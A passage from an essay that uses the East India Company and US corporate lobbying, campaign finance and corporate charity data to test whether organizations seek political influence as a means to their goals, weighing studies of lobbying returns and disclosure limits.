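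### A trading company with an army

Few businesses have grown as powerful as the English East India Company. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighboring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 men and governed much of India.

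Several unusual conditions made this possible. The company's charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. A letter from Calcutta took around six months to reach London, so the directors usually heard about a war too late to object. Taxes from conquered land paid for soldiers, who could conquer more. Most important, the Mughal empire had been losing control of its provinces since the early eighteenth century.

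The company's conduct at other times and places suggests that much depended on the weakness of its opponents. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughals while they were still strong, lost, and had to pay a fine and beg the emperor's pardon. In eighteenth-century Canton, the Chinese government required it to deal with licensed merchants and leave at the end of each trading season, and the company complied and bought its tea. Investors owned the company in all three cases, so a difference in its final goal probably doesn't explain why it behaved differently.

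It is doubtful whether conquest served that goal. Robert Clive, who commanded at Plassey, and many other officials came home with private fortunes. The directors often opposed expansion because of its cost. In 1772, seven years after it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the company ran short of cash and had to ask the British government for a loan.

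## What lobbying disclosures record and what they miss

A company's accounts record its growth but not its political influence, so researchers studying which organizations seek influence depend on what the law requires those organizations to disclose. Most of this research is American because the United States has unusually detailed records. The main source on lobbying is the reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007.

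### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers fewer people than the everyday word "lobbyist" does. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, contacts officials more than once for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning for a contact count toward the 20 percent. An organization with its own lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter.

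The same person has to meet all the conditions to count as a lobbyist under the act. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who receive the filings, give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, including some contacts with officials, while the other spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

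The best-known beneficiary of the 20 percent rule is Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader. He joined the law firm Alston & Bird in 2005 as a "special policy adviser" to corporate clients but didn't register as a lobbyist until 2016, supposedly because he spent less than 20 percent of his time on direct lobbying. The economists Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) suggest in *The Political Power of Firms* that he may have wanted to avoid the title of lobbyist because it could hurt him if he ran for office again.

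Undisclosed lobbying is often called shadow lobbying. It includes planning a campaign while a colleague contacts officials. Its extent is unknown, but the number of registered lobbyists fell from a peak of 14,825 in 2007 to 11,654 in 2018, while reported spending stayed at $3 billion or more a year. Bombardini and Trebbi think that most of the decline came from people avoiding registration. Under the U.S. Code, people who knowingly break the disclosure rules can be fined up to $200,000, and those who do so corruptly can be imprisoned for up to five years, but enforcement is lax.

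Some exemptions distort comparisons between organizations with different missions. A church's own communications with officials don't count as lobbying contacts. Government officials and associations of elected officials don't have to register either, although outside firms that lobby for them do. A count of registrants would therefore make churches and public agencies look less politically active than companies, even if they lobbied just as much.

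The act also leaves out many of the officials a regulated company would most want to influence. It covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff, the White House and political appointees, but generally not with career civil servants. So a company can discuss a draft regulation with the career official writing it without the discussion counting as a lobbying contact.

### What a quarterly report contains

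A report lists the general areas and specific issues the registrant lobbied on, including bill numbers, and the lobbyists who worked on them. It also lists the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted and gives an estimate of the money involved. The 2007 amendment, the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, made these reports quarterly instead of twice-yearly and shortened the filing deadline from 45 days to 20. It also required electronic filing and added a separate twice-yearly report on political contributions.

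Lobbyists don't have to report which official they contacted or what position they took. A lobbyist who spends an hour with the chair of the Senate Finance Committee need only report contacting the Senate. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people working for foreign governments and other foreign interests, does require the names of individual contacts, so such a rule is workable.

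In one of the official examples, a lobbyist whose client wants cheaper imports of a chemical reports the issue as "temporary tariff suspension for chemical X," with a bill number. A lobbyist for an American manufacturer of the same chemical that wanted to keep the tariff could use the same words.

The amounts are also approximate, because registrants round sums of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. Registrants can choose among accounting methods. Charities may use a tax-law definition that includes lobbying state governments and urging the public to contact legislators, which the standard method excludes, so a charity and a company that did the same things could report different amounts.

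Simply adding up the reports counts some money twice, because an organization with its own lobbyists includes the fees it pays to outside firms in its expenses, and those firms report the same fees as income. Bloomberg Government puts total spending in 2025 at about $5.3 billion, while another count of the federal filings comes to a record $5.08 billion. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* describes record third-quarter revenue at some firms and declines at others.

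Businesses account for a larger share of lobbying spending than of the groups that lobby. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of the research, reports that corporations and trade associations accounted for more than 84 percent of interest groups' federal lobbying spending, and groups organized around an issue or ideology for 2 percent. But in a study of 98 randomly chosen issues before Congress, business and professional groups made up 54 percent of the groups that lobbied. The rest included citizens' groups, unions, foundations and governments. The number of groups is more relevant to Goal Pursuit than the money they spend.

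An organization's absence from the filings is weak evidence that it stays out of politics. De Figueiredo and Richter cite findings that about 10 percent of publicly traded American firms lobbied on their own behalf. Many others rely on trade associations. The associations report their own lobbying, but a member that isn't registered generally doesn't have to report its dues.

### Linking reports to companies and bills

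Filers often misspell clients' names, so finding all of one company's reports takes work. LobbyView, a database created by the political scientist In Song Kim, links the reports to the identification numbers researchers use for company accounts, which lets them compare a company's lobbying with its revenue or number of employees.

LobbyView also links companies to legislation, using the bill numbers and titles that filers enter in their descriptions. Congress restarts its bill numbering every two years, so the report's date is needed to identify which bill a number refers to. Researchers can then look up the bill's sponsor and the committees that handled it.

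The bill numbers in lobbying disclosures show that a company lobbied on a bill, but not which side it took. They are also less informative for large bills. If Congress includes the tariff suspension for chemical X in a bill covering hundreds of products, the chemical's importer will appear alongside companies that have no interest in chemicals. The official guidance requires filers to describe the provisions that concern them, so the text of a filing may still show which part of the bill a company lobbied on.

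### The European register

The European Union's Transparency Register covers a wider range of activities, including indirect efforts to influence policy such as public campaigns and position papers. It has no 20 percent rule. Companies and other commercial interests estimate their annual spending within broad bands, which hides small changes.

Organizations need to join the European Union's lobbying register to meet European commissioners or get long-term passes to the Parliament. But they have no general legal duty to register, and the main penalty for breaking the register's rules is removal. Commissioners and senior Commission officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the date and subject. European records therefore often show who met whom, which American lobbying reports don't, though they seldom show exactly what the lobbyist asked for.

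### Adding up a company's political footprint

Lobbying is only one way to gain influence. Bombardini and Trebbi tried to put a dollar value on several of them and called the total a firm's political footprint. They studied 716 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2000 and 2024, and averaged the figures for 2015 and 2016.

| Component | How Bombardini and Trebbi priced it |
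|---|---|
| Campaign contributions | Donations by the company, its employees and its political action committee, at face value |
| Lobbying | Reported federal spending, at face value |
| Politically motivated charity | 14.3 percent of the grants made by the company's foundation |
| Employees' votes | $145.60 for each employee in the United States |
| Political connections | The estimated gain in federal contracts from hiring top executives out of federal agencies |

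The footprint averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue, far less than such companies typically spend on research or advertising. The median was about $2.6 million a year and the mean about $7 million. The median footprint was about a quarter of the $9.9 million that the median chief executive earned, although Bombardini and Trebbi, who make the comparison, describe the two amounts as comparable in scale.

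The largest component of a company's footprint is the estimated value of its employees' votes, which isn't spending. Every American employee, including those who can't vote, don't vote or disagree with their employer, counts for $145.60, an earlier estimate of what a vote is worth to a politician. A supermarket chain with 100,000 American employees would be credited with $14.56 million, twice the average company's entire footprint, even if it had never contacted an official, while a software company with 5,000 would be credited with $728,000.

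The number of American employees is an estimate based on the share of revenue that a company earns in the United States. This method would overcount the American workers of a clothing company that manufactures in Vietnam and sells in Ohio.

The estimate of donations is also generous, because Bombardini and Trebbi count everything that employees give. They cite a finding that only 16.7 percent of employees' donations go to candidates whom the employer's committee also supports, but argue that an executive's donation may replace one from the committee, in which case the two would not overlap.

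A more basic problem is that the components measure different things. Lobbying is valued at what the company pays, votes at what they are worth to a politician, and connections at what the company gains, so adding them mixes costs with benefits.

The footprint also leaves out activities for which there are no systematic data, such as public advocacy, "dark money" passed through nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, and fake grassroots support. For example, the energy company Entergy paid $55,000 through consultants for actors to attend and speak at New Orleans city council meetings in favor of a power plant. The council fined the company $5 million after the scheme was exposed.

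The footprint has two further limits as evidence about instrumental convergence. Much of it is influence a company has because it employs many people, whether or not it wanted influence, so it is better evidence about the usefulness of size than about Goal Pursuit. The S&P 500 also consists almost entirely of investor-owned firms, so the footprint can't be used to distinguish the usefulness hypothesis from the profit hypothesis.

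### Why spending is a poor measure of capture

Lobbying spending can be a poor measure of an industry's control over its regulator. If a regulator already does whatever the electric utilities want, the utilities have little reason to lobby. If a new director then proposes a strict pollution rule, they may hire ten lobbyists, and their spending will rise while their influence is falling.

Lobbying spending seems to rise when companies have more at stake. De Figueiredo and Richter report that it was 19 percent higher in budget periods in 38 American states. In 2025, when companies faced new tariffs, filings on trade rose by 42 percent, according to Bloomberg Government. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) argues that erratic federal policy gave every company a reason to pay more attention to Washington, whether to avoid tariffs or to get subsidies. Some of the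 record spending was therefore probably defensive.

A threat can also work without costing anything. A company might tell a legislator that it will fund a rival in her next primary if she votes for a certain bill. If she believes the threat and votes against the bill, the company doesn't have to spend the money, so the more credible such threats are, the less spending appears in the records.

Organizations can also substitute one kind of influence for another. Walmart gives little to members of Congress from Arkansas, where it has its headquarters, because these members will listen anyway to a company that so many of their voters depend on. AARP, which represents older Americans, gives nothing to candidates and relies on its ability to mobilize voters. Judged by donations alone, both would seem to have little influence.

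Even successful lobbying may leave no visible result. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) note in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* that companies often lobby to block a proposal, and if they succeed, the law stays as it was. It is hard to know what would have happened without the lobbying, which also makes it hard to estimate companies' returns from it. Proving capture also requires evidence that the resulting policy is against the public interest.

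### Meetings, comments and the wording of documents

Newer measures are meant to capture some of what spending reports leave out. White House visitor records, for example, show which executives visited and which officials they met, and researchers have compared these meetings with movements in the companies' share prices. But a meeting doesn't show that the official agreed with the executive, and an administration can stop publishing its visitor records, as Donald Trump's did in 2017.

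Other researchers work with text. Karam Kang traced particular energy policies through different bills to connect them with the groups that lobbied on them. More recently, Kim and others have used language models to infer from lobbying reports whether a group supported or opposed a bill. This is a promising way to fill in the missing positions, although a neutral description gives a model little evidence of which side the filer took.

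Comments on proposed regulations show more directly what organizations want. Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite public comments, so companies, charities and unions all put their requests on record. Researchers can compare those requests with the final rule. A match doesn't prove that a comment changed the rule, because the agency may already have been planning the change. A comment also isn't always independent evidence of what its author wants, since some nonprofits comment on the same rules as the companies that fund them.

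## What lobbying returns to those who pay for it

If political influence is useful for almost any goal, it should usually be worth its cost, and organizations should try to get it when it is. Economists have tested both predictions mainly on American companies, because they can measure the benefit to a company in dollars. Some find enormous returns, which makes it puzzling that most companies don't lobby in their own names.

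### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake. If companies could buy policy the way they buy steel, they would have kept spending until another dollar brought in barely more than a dollar, and total spending would have been far higher.

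Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained thirty years later. Defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts. The sugar industry gave $192,000 in 1985, the year the House voted on its subsidy. By one estimate, the subsidy would have lost by 210 votes to 203 without the money. The subsidy then cost consumers about $1 billion a year.

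At such rates of return, companies should have been eager to donate. But 40 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had no political action committee, the fund through which a company's employees give to candidates. Legal limits can't explain this, because only 4 percent of the committees' contributions to congressional candidates came close to the $10,000 maximum.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that interest groups give little because they get little for it. Most campaign money comes from individuals, who give for much the same reasons they give to charity. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying over 1997 and 1998, ten times what their political action committees contributed to campaigns. This suggests that they consider lobbying the better investment, but it only partly resolves the puzzle of why they spend so little to influence policy,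 since $1.5 billion a year was less than a tenth of a percent of the federal budget. Even Bombardini and Trebbi's much broader measure, the political footprint, averages only about 0.05 percent of a large company's revenue.

### The 22,000 percent return

The best-known estimate of what lobbying pays is based on a 2004 tax break. At the time, American companies owed tax on most of their foreign profits only when they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act gave them one year to do so at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35.

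*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the savings that companies disclosed in their audited accounts with their lobbying spending. According to a press report of the totals, quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large multinationals spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion. That is about $220 for every dollar, or 22,000 percent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

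The calculation attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, but Congress had other reasons to cut corporate taxes that year. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was imposing tariffs until Congress repealed it. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, which companies wanted back in some other form. Exporters without much money abroad lobbied for a different tax cut and got that too. Congress was therefore likely to give business some kind of relief, and lobbying may mostly have affected how Congress divided it.

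The savings are also smaller than they look. Without the holiday, many companies would have left their profits abroad and paid nothing for the time being, so they didn't really save the difference between 35 percent and 5.25 percent. The law is also famous partly because it passed. Mazza himself called it an exception, and companies' later lobbying for a second holiday failed.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

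Suppose, hypothetically, that a group of companies spends $10 million lobbying for a tax break worth $2 billion to them, and Congress passes it. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives $200 per dollar spent. But if the tax break had a 40 percent chance of passing without any lobbying, and the lobbying raised this to 42 percent, then the lobbying was worth 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is $4 per dollar spent.

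Whether the companies should spend more depends on what the next dollar would return, not on the average of $4. If the last $1 million raised the chance by 0.1 percentage points, it yielded $2 million in expectation. If another $1 million would raise it by only 0.04 points, it would yield $800,000, and the companies should keep the money. They can be right to stop at $10 million even if a newspaper could accurately report that they got back 200 times what they spent.

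Failed campaigns lower the figure further. If ten such groups each spend $10 million and only one gets its tax break, the successful group still receives $200 for every dollar it spent, but the ten together receive only $20 per dollar. A plausible answer to Tullock is that companies spend little on politics, even when the stakes are huge, because another dollar would hardly change the outcome.

By the same reasoning, Eli Lilly's $8.52 million was worth spending if it raised the chance of a $2 billion saving by a little over 0.4 percentage points. But the company also had reason to let others pay for the lobbying, because the tax holiday was open to companies that hadn't lobbied for it. About 840 companies used it.

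Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to measure the marginal return on political spending for the same law. They estimated how much of the increase in each company's political spending, during the Congress that passed the law, came from its interest in the holiday. To separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies, they used the politics of the member of Congress to whom each company had given the most in the past, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier ratio.

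Chen and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound, but it is hard to interpret even as one. The tax holiday offered every company the same rate, so one company's extra lobbying could raise its own savings only by making the law more likely to pass or by improving its terms, which would also benefit other companies. Since every company in the comparison got the holiday, the estimate may partly reflect that companies with more money abroad lobbied harder.

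### Energy policy

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied failed policies as well as successful ones. Of the 538 energy policies Kang collected from bills introduced in 2007 and 2008, 45 became law. Kang counted policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, an energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress later included the extension in the bank bailout.

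Companies don't report what they spend on each policy, so Kang inferred it from a model. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy) decide which policies to lobby on and spend until another dollar would bring in just a dollar. Kang estimates that their lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Where coalitions lobbied on both sides, about a fifth of their effects canceled out.

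Lobbying could still be profitable because so much was at stake. The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, so a change of 0.05 percentage points in its chance of being enacted would be worth $400,000. The coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Kang calculates the return on each policy and finds that the four coalitions made average profits of 137 to 152 percent, getting back about $2.40 to $2.50 for each dollar they spent.

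These returns are high for a business investment but far below 22,000 percent. They also depend on the model's assumption that coalitions lobby only when they expect to gain, so the model would have shown some profit with almost any data. Kang's estimate is therefore better evidence of how large the profit is than of whether there is one. Kang also warns that the results leave out any proposals that lobbying kept from being introduced.

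### The advantage of the status quo

Lobbyists seem better at stopping policy changes than at getting them. In Kang's model, a coalition that spends $3 million unopposed can raise the chance of a policy it likes by at most 0.05 percentage points, but can lower the chance of one it dislikes by as much as 1.2 points. The 1.2-point figure is very uncertain, and the gap may disappear if the model uses a different mathematical form.

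Better evidence comes from Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed 98 randomly chosen issues from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed lobbyists and other advocates. As Kang summarizes their findings, lobbying generally had very little effect. Groups with more resources than their opponents were somewhat more likely to succeed when they were defending existing policy. A new law has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages. Supporters also have to get busy legislators interested, while opponents can say that nobody knows what the change would do. At least one coalition lobbied on most of the 538 policies in Kang's data, but more than 70 percent of all the policies never reached the floor of either house.

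Influence is therefore more useful for some goals than for others. A charity that wants a new disability benefit has to win at every stage, while a company that wants to keep the present law can lose at several stages and still succeed.

### Climate lobbying

In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a climate bill that never became law. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimate that lobbying lowered its chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

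Meng and Rode's estimate of thirteen percentage points is 260 times Kang's average. Both may be right, since Meng and Rode measured all the lobbying on one of the most important bills of its time, while Kang's average includes many proposals that no committee seriously considered. But with estimates this far apart, a single figure for the return on lobbying could be misleading.

Climate lobbying also shows how closely companies' political activity follows their business interests. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu 2024, updated May 2026) examines the lobbying reports of US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025. It infers each company's position mainly from whether its executives gave more to Republicans or to Democrats. Among companies that lobbied on climate, spending against climate action averaged $267,000 a year and spending in favor of it averaged $195,000. Utilities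 that depended on coal and gas lobbied more against climate action, while those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it.

Since 2010, companies that lobbied more heavily against climate action have also had higher share returns. An increase of one standard deviation in this lobbying was associated with an additional return of nearly 3 percent a year. Leippold and colleagues think the returns were higher because investors saw these companies as risky, not because the lobbying raised profits. Investors pay less for a risky share, so they earn a higher return from the same profits. If the lobbying had brought unexpected profits, the companies' earnings should have beaten expectations, but they did not. Share prices also tended to fall when companies disclosed the lobbying. Investors apparently took heavy lobbying as a sign that a company had a lot to fear from regulation.

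### Share prices and revenue

Researchers disagree about whether lobbying in general benefits shareholders. *Is Lobbying Valuable?* (Lee and Lincoln, 2020) reviews work on both sides. Chen, Parsley and Yang (2015) found unusually high share returns only among the companies that lobbied most intensively. Hadani and Schuler (2013) studied 1,114 companies between 1998 and 2008 and found lower market values among those with more political spending and among those with former public officials on their boards.

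In their own analysis of 1998 to 2015, Lee and Lincoln also found a negative relationship between lobbying and company value. They measured value with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. It averaged 1.85 for companies that lobbied and 2.85 for those that didn't, and the relationship remained negative after they accounted for other differences between the two groups.

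The cost of lobbying probably doesn't reduce a company's value this much, because it is so small compared with revenue. A more plausible explanation is that companies turn to politics when they face a threat or run out of ways to grow. Another is that lobbying is a sign of managers who spend the owners' money on themselves. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that executives may like being part of the Washington establishment, which would make political spending a private benefit of running a large company.

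*How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* (2020) reaches a different conclusion by studying share prices when Congress tightened the lobbying rules in September 2007. Prices fell further at companies that spent more on lobbying. Investors seem to have expected the law to make lobbying less effective and leave shareholders worse off. This is more direct evidence than comparing companies that lobby with those that don't, though it comes from a single event during the first weeks of a credit crisis.

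Lobbying may also help companies grow. In *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim (2018) found that a 10 percent increase in lobbying spending led to a 3 percent increase in revenue. Their estimate relies on the fact that lobbying becomes more valuable to a company when a legislator from near its headquarters joins a committee handling bills it cares about.

This estimate is hard to believe as the return on an additional dollar of lobbying. In most industries, the median company that lobbies spends $40,000 or $50,000 a year. For a company with $1 billion in revenue and a lobbying budget of $50,000, the estimate implies that another $5,000 would bring in $30 million. If that were true, the company would surely spend the $5,000. A well-placed legislator probably also helps local employers in other ways, and Huneeus and Kim's method would attribute that help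 to lobbying.

Huneeus and Kim are mainly concerned that lobbying lets less efficient companies take business, workers and capital from more efficient ones. In their 2018 draft, they put the loss at 22 percent of American productivity, while in the 2021 version they estimate that ending lobbying would raise productivity by 6 percent. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, argues that lobbying can also raise productivity if the most efficient companies bear the heaviest burdens and lobby to reduce them. A company's private return can be high in either case, so the dispute about productivity doesn't affect whether influence is useful to it.

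### Which companies lobby

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) studied publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent ever lobbied, and these were mainly the largest, according to LSE's summary of the findings, *The largest firms do the most lobbying and rarely stop* (2015). A company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. If that chance stayed the same every year, about half of the companies lobbying in a given year would lobby in every one of the next eight years.

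The share of companies that lobby was about the same a decade later, when Huneeus and Kim counted 766 out of 7,646. It ranges by industry from about 5 percent in finance and insurance to 23 percent among utilities, which often need government approval for their prices and power plants.

Kerr and colleagues attribute the persistence of lobbying to the cost of getting started. A company new to Washington has to find lobbyists, learn which committees matter and get to know their members, or pay for a lobbyist who already knows them. Lobbying then costs it less in later years. When legislation on visas for skilled foreign workers expired, companies that already lobbied turned to the issue, but few smaller companies started lobbying.

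Costs like these also explain why large companies dominate lobbying. Raising the chance of a favorable law by 0.1 percentage points is worth $2 million to a company with $2 billion at stake. It is worth only $20,000, less than one lobbyist's salary, to a company with $20 million at stake.

Entry costs are a less convincing explanation for what companies did after they had established themselves in Washington. Companies became much more active there in the 1970s, when they felt threatened by new regulation.

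According to *Business of America is Lobbying* (2012), corporate lobbying kept growing in the 1980s, when the government had become much friendlier to business, and grew faster from the mid-1990s. Between 1998 and 2008, inflation-adjusted lobbying spending rose faster than the federal budget or the number of bills. Companies may have learned that lobbying could gain them advantages as well as defend them. But lobbyists also have a personal interest in persuading their employers to lobby more, and spending records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

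The case for Goal Realization is reasonably good for large companies. Influence probably pays for itself on average when a company has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, and more reliably when the company wants to keep the law as it is. But Goal Realization covers a wide range of goals, and almost all of these estimates are about profit. There is some evidence that lobbying gets universities more earmarked federal money if their legislators sit on the right committee, but more money doesn't necessarily mean better teaching or research.

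The evidence supports Goal Pursuit less well. The owners of publicly traded companies want profit, and the benefits of influence are best documented for that goal. Yet about nine in ten of these companies don't lobby in their own names, although some act through trade associations. The rest may have judged correctly that influence would cost them more than it brought in. That would be compatible with Bostrom's cautious version of the thesis, but not with the idea that nearly every capable organization seeks power. If cost is the reason, cooperatives and charities should also begin to lobby once they are large enough and have enough at stake, even without shareholders to enrich.

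## Campaign money, corporate charity, think tanks and model bills

A company that never hires a lobbyist can still fund a candidate, give to a charity in a legislator's district, pay for a think tank's research or help write a bill. Bombardini and Trebbi reproduce a Philip Morris diagram, the "influence wheel," that lists many such methods and became public through the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s. An organization that switches among methods according to what works is probably pursuing influence on purpose. The case for Goal Pursuit is weaker if each method has a separate explanation, such as an executive's politics or a tradition of local giving.

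### The legal routes for campaign money

Since 1907, federal law has barred American companies from giving their own money to federal candidates. Employees can still give to candidates through a political action committee (PAC), and executives can also donate as individuals. Edoardo Teso, cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, found that company directors and executives make 19 percent of all federal campaign donations.

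Until 2010, companies and unions also couldn't spend their own funds on advertisements urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, or on broadcasts naming one shortly before an election. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to show a film about Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court struck down both restrictions in *Citizens United v. FEC*. It kept the disclosure rules, and the ban on direct contributions still stands, according to a summary by the FEC, the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law.

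Two months later, an appeals court ruled that groups that spend money independently of candidates could accept donations of any size. These groups, called super PACs, can take money from individuals, companies and unions, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*. They raised more than $5 billion for the 2024 elections, and AI companies have since funded super PACs of their own.

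Donors can fund politics anonymously, with what is called "dark money", through a "social welfare" nonprofit. Such a group can spend at most half its budget on politics, but a grant to another social welfare nonprofit doesn't count as political spending. The first group can therefore spend 50 cents of a donated dollar on politics and grant the other 50 to a second group, which spends 25 cents on politics and grants 25 to a third. If the third group spends half of that, 87.5 cents have gone to politics.

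In June 2026, the Supreme Court also ended the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion that the government may not restrict campaign money in order to keep donors from gaining influence or access. Justice Kagan objected in her dissent that donors can give up to $500,000 through the parties, compared with $7,000 to a single candidate.

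### Do donors get meetings?

Donors do seem to gain access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed the offices of 191 House members to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who had agreed to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only 64 of the offices, chosen at random. It told the other 127 only that local constituents wanted a meeting.

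Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, report that the member of Congress or chief of staff met the group at 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 percent) and at 3 of the other 127 (2.4 percent). The group got a meeting of some kind at 48 percent of the offices that knew and 43 percent of the others, so the donations mainly helped it see more senior people.

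The emails didn't specify who had received the donations, so the offices were not necessarily rewarding their own donors. They may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors cared more about the bill. The experiment also doesn't show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

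But CREDO had no profit to gain from banning a chemical. The experiment is therefore evidence that an organization with a noncommercial goal and donors among its members can get access to officials, which studies of share prices can't show.

### The value of backing the winner

The result of a very close election is partly chance, so companies that backed the winner should be much like companies that backed the loser. If their share prices diverge after the vote, it is probably because investors expect the winner to help his backers. Two studies used this idea and reached very different answers.

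In special elections held to fill vacant seats in Congress, shares in companies that had donated to the winner returned about 3 percent more than shares in companies that had donated to the loser, Akey (2015) found in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*. Akey's 2013 draft used 13 of these elections, each decided by five percentage points or less, and estimated the difference at 1.7 to 6.8 percent, depending on the statistical model and the number of days covered.

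Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch studied nearly 19,000 elections over three decades, including races for governor and state legislatures. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that, in an early version of the study, a company's share price rose by 0.05 percent on average when a candidate it had donated to narrowly won, which could easily have been chance. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fowler and colleagues say they can rule out an effect larger than 0.3 percent, a tenth of Akey's published figure.

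Akey preferred special elections because each takes place on its own day. After a general election, a share price may move because of hundreds of other results, including which party controls Congress. But this noise should make an estimate less precise without pulling it toward zero, and Fowler and colleagues' estimate is precise enough to exclude an effect of 3 percent. Including less powerful state legislators can't explain the gap either, since Fowler and colleagues found no effect for Senate races or governors alone.

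The most likely reason for the disagreement is Akey's small sample. The draft has 234 cases in which a company donated to only one of the candidates, but they come from 13 elections. If bad news hit the oil industry in the same week that its preferred candidate lost, several oil companies would show a loss that had nothing to do with the vote. Also, all but one of the elections were for the House, and 3 percent of a $10 billion company is $300 million, which is a large effect for one new representative to have.

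Akey agrees that a donation of a few thousand dollars couldn't produce such large gains and treats donations as a sign of a broader relationship. The companies spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress. Senator John Thune, for example, had lobbied for a railroad before his election and received a donation from it. In his first year in office, he added a provision to a transport bill that let the railroad apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. A government body later rejected the application as too risky for taxpayers.

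Studying only close elections also leaves out the most powerful incumbents, who rarely face close races. So Fowler and colleagues used betting odds from 119 Senate races to test whether share prices moved as a candidate's chances changed. They again found no significant effect.

Their result is more credible for a typical donation. It contradicts the idea that companies can buy very valuable favors this way, but it doesn't mean that they waste their money. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of $10,000 would easily repay that, but it would be a thousandth of 1 percent of the company's value, far too little for any study of share prices to detect. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports their result, finding that major decisions on campaign finance rules had no apparent effect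 on the share prices of the companies concerned. Investors did react when Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, which suggests that they take lobbying more seriously than donations.

### Charity that follows committee seats

Politicians can also benefit from money that companies give to charity. If a company's foundation pays for a new youth center, the local representative can attend the opening and take some of the credit. Foundations have to list their grants in their tax filings, so researchers can see where the money goes, but companies that give directly to a charity don't have to disclose the gift.

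*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that when a representative joined a committee that handled issues a large company lobbied on, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district. The analysis accounts for places that a foundation always favors, such as the area around headquarters. The paper also found that nonprofits with a member of Congress on their board were four times as likely to receive grants as similar ones without.

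"Tax-Exempt Lobbying" estimates that 6.3 percent of corporate charity may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what corporate PACs contribute. If that percentage holds for all corporate giving, politically motivated giving came to $2.3 billion in 2023. The finding is evidence of what companies try to do, but it doesn't show that members of Congress did anything in return.

### Charities and think tanks as messengers

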